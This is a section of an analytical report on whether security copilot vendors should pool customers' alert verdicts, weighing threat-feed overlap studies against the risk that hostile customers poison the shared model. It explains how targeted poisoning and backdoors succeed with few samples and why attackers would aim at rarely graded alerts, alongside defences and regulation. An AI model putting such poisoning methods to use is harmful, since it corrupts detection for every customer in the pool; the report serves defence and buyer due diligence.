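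## Whether the benefit of pooling outweighs the risk

Influence caps, expert checks and staged releases all take money or time. A vendor could avoid much of this expense and work, and the risk of cross-customer contamination, by never letting one customer's verdicts affect another customer. Pooling is therefore worthwhile only if customers benefit enough from one another's verdicts to justify the safeguards and the risk.

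A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose other customers' verdicts let company B block 20 more phishing campaigns a year, each with a 1% chance of leading to a serious break-in. Pooling then prevents 0.2 break-ins a year at B, or one every five years. Suppose also that a campaign has a 50% chance of causing a break-in if the attacker first poisons the pool to hide it. Poisoning would have to succeed against B once every two and a half years to cancel the benefit. On these numbers, pooling is worthwhile for B, but there is little public evidence on how many extra campaigns it stops.

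### How much customers learn from one another

The ideal study would count how many threats seen at one of a vendor's customers later reached others, and measure how much warning those later customers had. Vendors could do this from their own records. Outside researchers have mostly compared threat feeds, which are lists of malicious addresses, websites and files that companies and volunteers publish or sell.

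In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues collected 47 feeds of internet addresses from December 2017 to July 2018 and grouped them by type of attack. For scanning, in which a computer probes others for weaknesses, 73% of the addresses appeared in only one feed. The share was 88% for password guessing and over 97% for each of the other types, such as spam and malware.

Expensive feeds overlap just as little. *A different cup of TI* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors in a market where such feeds cost about $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 hacking groups, yet on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the addresses, domains and files linked to those groups appeared in both feeds. *TIBlender* (2026) also found little overlap. Its software gathers warnings from social media, and each of six public feeds lacked between 83.0%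 and 99.6% of its findings.

Low overlap between threat feeds could mean that each source sees only a small part of the same attacks, in which case pooling would fill the gaps. It could also mean that a threat seen in one place rarely appears in another, in which case one customer's discovery would seldom help another. A feed that has little in common with the others brings mostly new entries, though these help the buyer only if they match attacks on it. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites the low overlap between paid feeds as a sign that buying them would add little coverage, which doesn't follow.

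The overlap was highest for scanning and password guessing, which hit many organisations indiscriminately, so pooled warnings should be most useful there. But these attacks are often less dangerous. Li and colleagues point out that knowing which computer is probing the whole internet for decades-old flaws is less useful than knowing which one is targeting your own industry.

These studies may understate what a security copilot could gain from pooling because they compare lists of addresses. An attacker can easily switch to a new address but may keep the same email design or technique, which a shared classifier could recognise.

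### How much earlier the warning comes

Bouwman and colleagues studied two paid feeds and found that when an item appeared in both, the second vendor listed it more than a month after the first on average. If the vendors had shared their findings, the slower one's customers could have had a month's notice. But the average is based on only 44 items. Bouwman and colleagues also treated items as valid for up to 360 days, so some of the later sightings may have been separate attacks.

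A larger feed is not necessarily faster. In the study by Li and colleagues, the second-smallest scanning feed was no slower than several feeds that added more than ten times as many addresses a day. The software in *TIBlender* was first to find 18.7% of the 1,126 items it shared with public feeds, so the feeds were at least as fast for the rest.

The test by Zheleva and colleagues comes closest to measuring the benefit of pooled verdicts. Trusted users in that test reported more than a third of spam campaigns at least a day before other users did. That is a large gain, but the test covered only spam at one email provider, and companies' alerts may behave differently.

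A group with many members doesn't necessarily have many independent observers. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members and the largest of its kind known at the time. The coalition mostly gathered information from existing industry sources.

Vendors claim much more for their networks. Vincenzo Iozzo, then a senior director at CrowdStrike, said that if an attacker is detected on one machine, "all of your offensive infrastructure has to be scrapped". If vendors saw that much of each attacker's infrastructure, two vendors tracking the same groups should have listed more of the same addresses. The comparison only partly tests this claim, because it covered what the vendors published with their reports, not everything their products blocked. Ironscales claims to shield every mailbox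 as soon as one customer confirms an attack, but that describes how quickly it distributes protection and doesn't show how many of those mailboxes would ever have received the email.

Customers may also value pooling because shared "harmless" verdicts would save analysts' time. In interviews for the 2020 study, 14 security professionals who used paid feeds seemed to care more about saving that time than about catching every threat.

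### What customers risk

One error can reach every customer at once. The antivirus false alarms of 2013 and the CrowdStrike outage each affected thousands of customers within hours. If thousands of companies had break-ins in the same week, they would compete for the same recovery specialists. The invented example leaves this out, so B's expected loss is the same whether or not other companies suffer at the same time.

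A larger pool is also a more valuable target. If poisoning a pool of 10,000 customers costs no more than poisoning a pool of 100, the attacker gets 100 times as many potential victims.

Customers can't inspect one another's contributions either. Li and colleagues warn that when a service combines data from many contributors, information about where the data came from and how somebody collected it can disappear. They also found errors that simple checks would have caught:

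- 21 of the 47 feeds contained addresses belonging to very popular websites.
- 12 feeds contained reserved addresses, which should never appear on the public internet.
- One paid service's malware feed contained 3,489 addresses of content delivery networks, whose servers each carry many websites, so blocking one could cut off legitimate sites.

The study does not attribute any of these errors to poisoning. They were detectable because a feed is a list that a buyer can check. A copilot's customer sees only the suggestion, not the verdicts behind it.

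### Whether a larger pool dilutes an attacker

Vendors could reply that one hostile customer hardly counts among thousands of honest ones. For a simple pool of verdicts, the attacker's share is:

false verdicts ÷ (false verdicts + honest customers × fraction that see the pattern × verdicts from each)

The table assumes that the attacker sends 50 false verdicts and that each honest customer who sees the pattern sends ten correct ones.

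| Honest customers | Half of them see the pattern | One in 1,000 sees it | None of them sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 98% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 83% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 33% | 100% |

Honest customers' verdicts dilute the false ones well for the common pattern. Dilution also helps with the rare pattern, but honest verdicts outnumber false ones only once the pool has more than 5,000 honest customers. If no other customer has seen the attacker's technique yet, a larger pool makes no difference.

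The calculation also assumes that the number of attackers stays the same as the pool grows. If one customer in 1,000 is hostile, a pool ten times as large has ten times as many of them, and their share of the verdicts does not fall.

The American standards agency, NIST (2025), reaches a similar conclusion in its guide to attacks on machine learning. Attackers who use wrong labels to make a model worse at everything may need to supply a large percentage of the training data, and ordinary accuracy checks usually reveal the damage. Changing the model's answer for a few chosen cases takes only "several poisoned samples" if the attacker controls the labels. Corrupting a whole category of cases takes a number of samples proportional to the size of that category, however large the rest of the dataset is.

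NIST adds that researchers mostly study targeted attacks by people who cannot choose the labels, because choosing them makes the attack so easy. A customer who grades alerts can choose the labels, unlike the people who poisoned antivirus products.

"Several" is probably too low where honest customers grade the same kind of case. In the federated experiment with circles and donuts, relabelling 2% of the circle images had no effect. Alina Oprea, a co-author of the guide, said in NIST's announcement of an earlier edition that an attacker could succeed by controlling a few dozen training samples.

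A tiny share can be enough for some attacks. Souly and colleagues needed a near-constant number of poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, regardless of the size of the training set. Their result is closest to the last column of the table, where no honest verdict contradicts the attacker's.

Dilution protects alerts that many honest customers grade, so a competent attacker will target alerts that few of them grade. A vendor that cites the size of its whole customer base as a defense has not addressed this attack, which is the one most likely to work.

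### Designs that pool less

A vendor can keep some of the benefit of pooling without letting customers' verdicts flow freely.

| Design | What customers still share | What they give up | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool observations but not verdicts | Where and how often something has appeared | Other analysts' judgement | Stage misleading activity |
| Pool only "malicious" verdicts | Warnings | Help with closing false alarms | Get something harmless blocked |
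| Shared base model with local adjustment | General knowledge of attacks | Other customers' later corrections | Poison the base or one customer's adjustments |
| Labels from vendor staff only | Experts' judgement | The number and variety of customers' verdicts | Deceive or bribe the experts |

Arctic Wolf, for example, pools observations when it checks whether an address has recently signed in at other customers. No customer can add a false opinion, which removes the easiest attack. But an address that appears at 100 companies could belong to a criminal or to a payroll provider, and an analyst can't tell which from the count alone. Attackers can also influence observations. NIST describes detectors for industrial equipment that retrain on data from the plant, where an attacker can imitate faulty sensors during training so that the detector later misses a real attack.

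Pooling only "malicious" verdicts rules out the errors that are hardest to notice, but it can also discard most of the feedback a triage tool would learn from. Most of the incidents that Microsoft's customers graded were false or benign positives, and a vendor with similar data would have to leave those verdicts out of the pool.

With a shared base and local adjustment, every customer starts from the same model, and its analysts' corrections change only its own copy. Like the triage agent's stored lessons, this suits facts that hold at only one company, but analysts can correct only the errors they see. B's staff can fix a false alarm about a harmless program, but an attack that the base model misses gives them no alert to correct. The safety of this design therefore depends on who labels the data for the base model.

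Labels from the vendor's own analysts remove the easiest form of poisoning, but a vendor without a managed service may not have enough analysts to supply them. Its analysts will also be slower to learn about a new attack that only customers have seen.

A vendor can pool some kinds of verdict and not others. There is a good case for pooling "malicious" verdicts about links, because they hold for every customer and an expert can check them. The case is weak for letting pooled verdicts close alerts about unusual sign-ins, where the right answer depends on the company.

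### What official guidance asks for

NIST's guide describes attacks and defences but requires nothing of vendors. It calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and suggests controlling access to training data, checking it and recording where it came from.

One defence in the guide that could suit pooled verdicts is to split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and combine the models' votes. If a vendor split its data into 50 parts and put all of each tenant's verdicts in the same part, one hostile tenant could corrupt only one vote in 50. The defence would again be weak on rare alerts, because most of the 50 models would have no examples of them. NIST also cautions that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers, and that some methods of cleaning training data failed to protect malware classifiers.

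In May 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners published guidance on AI data security that advises organisations to track where their data came from and verify that nobody has tampered with it. These checks would not stop a false verdict from a real customer, because it comes from a genuine source and arrives unaltered.

The European Union's AI Act is binding and covers both honest errors and attacks. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. In a feedback loop, a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, for example when an analyst accepts a copilot's wrong suggestion and that approval enters the training data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) classifies these loops as a problem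 that can arise without an attacker. Article 15 separately requires measures against data poisoning "where appropriate".

The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". A paying customer who grades alerts is arguably authorised, though the article's sentence on data poisoning does not use that phrase.

Article 15 probably doesn't apply to most security copilots, because it covers only high-risk systems. Safety components of critical infrastructure count as high-risk, but under an explanatory passage of the Act, components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). In May 2026, the Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives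 AI that monitors an energy grid's networks for cyber threats as an example of a system that is not high-risk.

That example describes a system that alerts security staff and operates independently of the equipment that controls the grid. A copilot that could disconnect that equipment by itself would fit the description less well, so its status is less certain.

Even for high-risk systems, the requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including critical infrastructure, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws already cover. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. The regulation also lets some high-risk products satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity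 requirements by meeting those of the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products.

### Questions for a vendor

Buyers will therefore have to rely mostly on the vendor for assurance. A vendor can answer the following questions without revealing thresholds that would help an attacker.

1. *How many of the attacks you stopped for us last year did you recognise because of another customer's verdict, and how much earlier did you stop them?* A figure from the buyer's own account would measure the benefit of pooling. The total number of customers or threats in the network would not.

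2. *Which actions by other customers' analysts can change our results?* The answer should cover grades, ratings, written corrections and closed cases separately. A vendor that replies only that it keeps customers' data isolated has answered a question about privacy.

3. *If only three customers have seen a type of alert, how far can one of them move the shared verdict?* A good answer would describe a cap for each type of alert, or a rule that the system abstains or asks an expert. A vendor that mentions only its thousands of customers is relying on dilution where dilution is weakest.

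4. *Have you given false verdicts from a test tenant and measured what changed for the others?* A vendor that has done this can say which kinds of alert it tested and how many results changed. An overall accuracy figure is not a substitute.

5. *Can another customer's "harmless" verdict help to close our alert before your staff or ours have looked at it?* If so, contamination could hide an attack without anybody noticing. The buyer should ask whether it can switch this off while still receiving warnings.

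6. *If you found out today that a customer had been sending false verdicts for six months, how long would it take you to remove their effect and recheck the alerts you closed?* A time taken from a practice exercise would be good evidence that the vendor keeps the necessary records of verdicts and old alerts.
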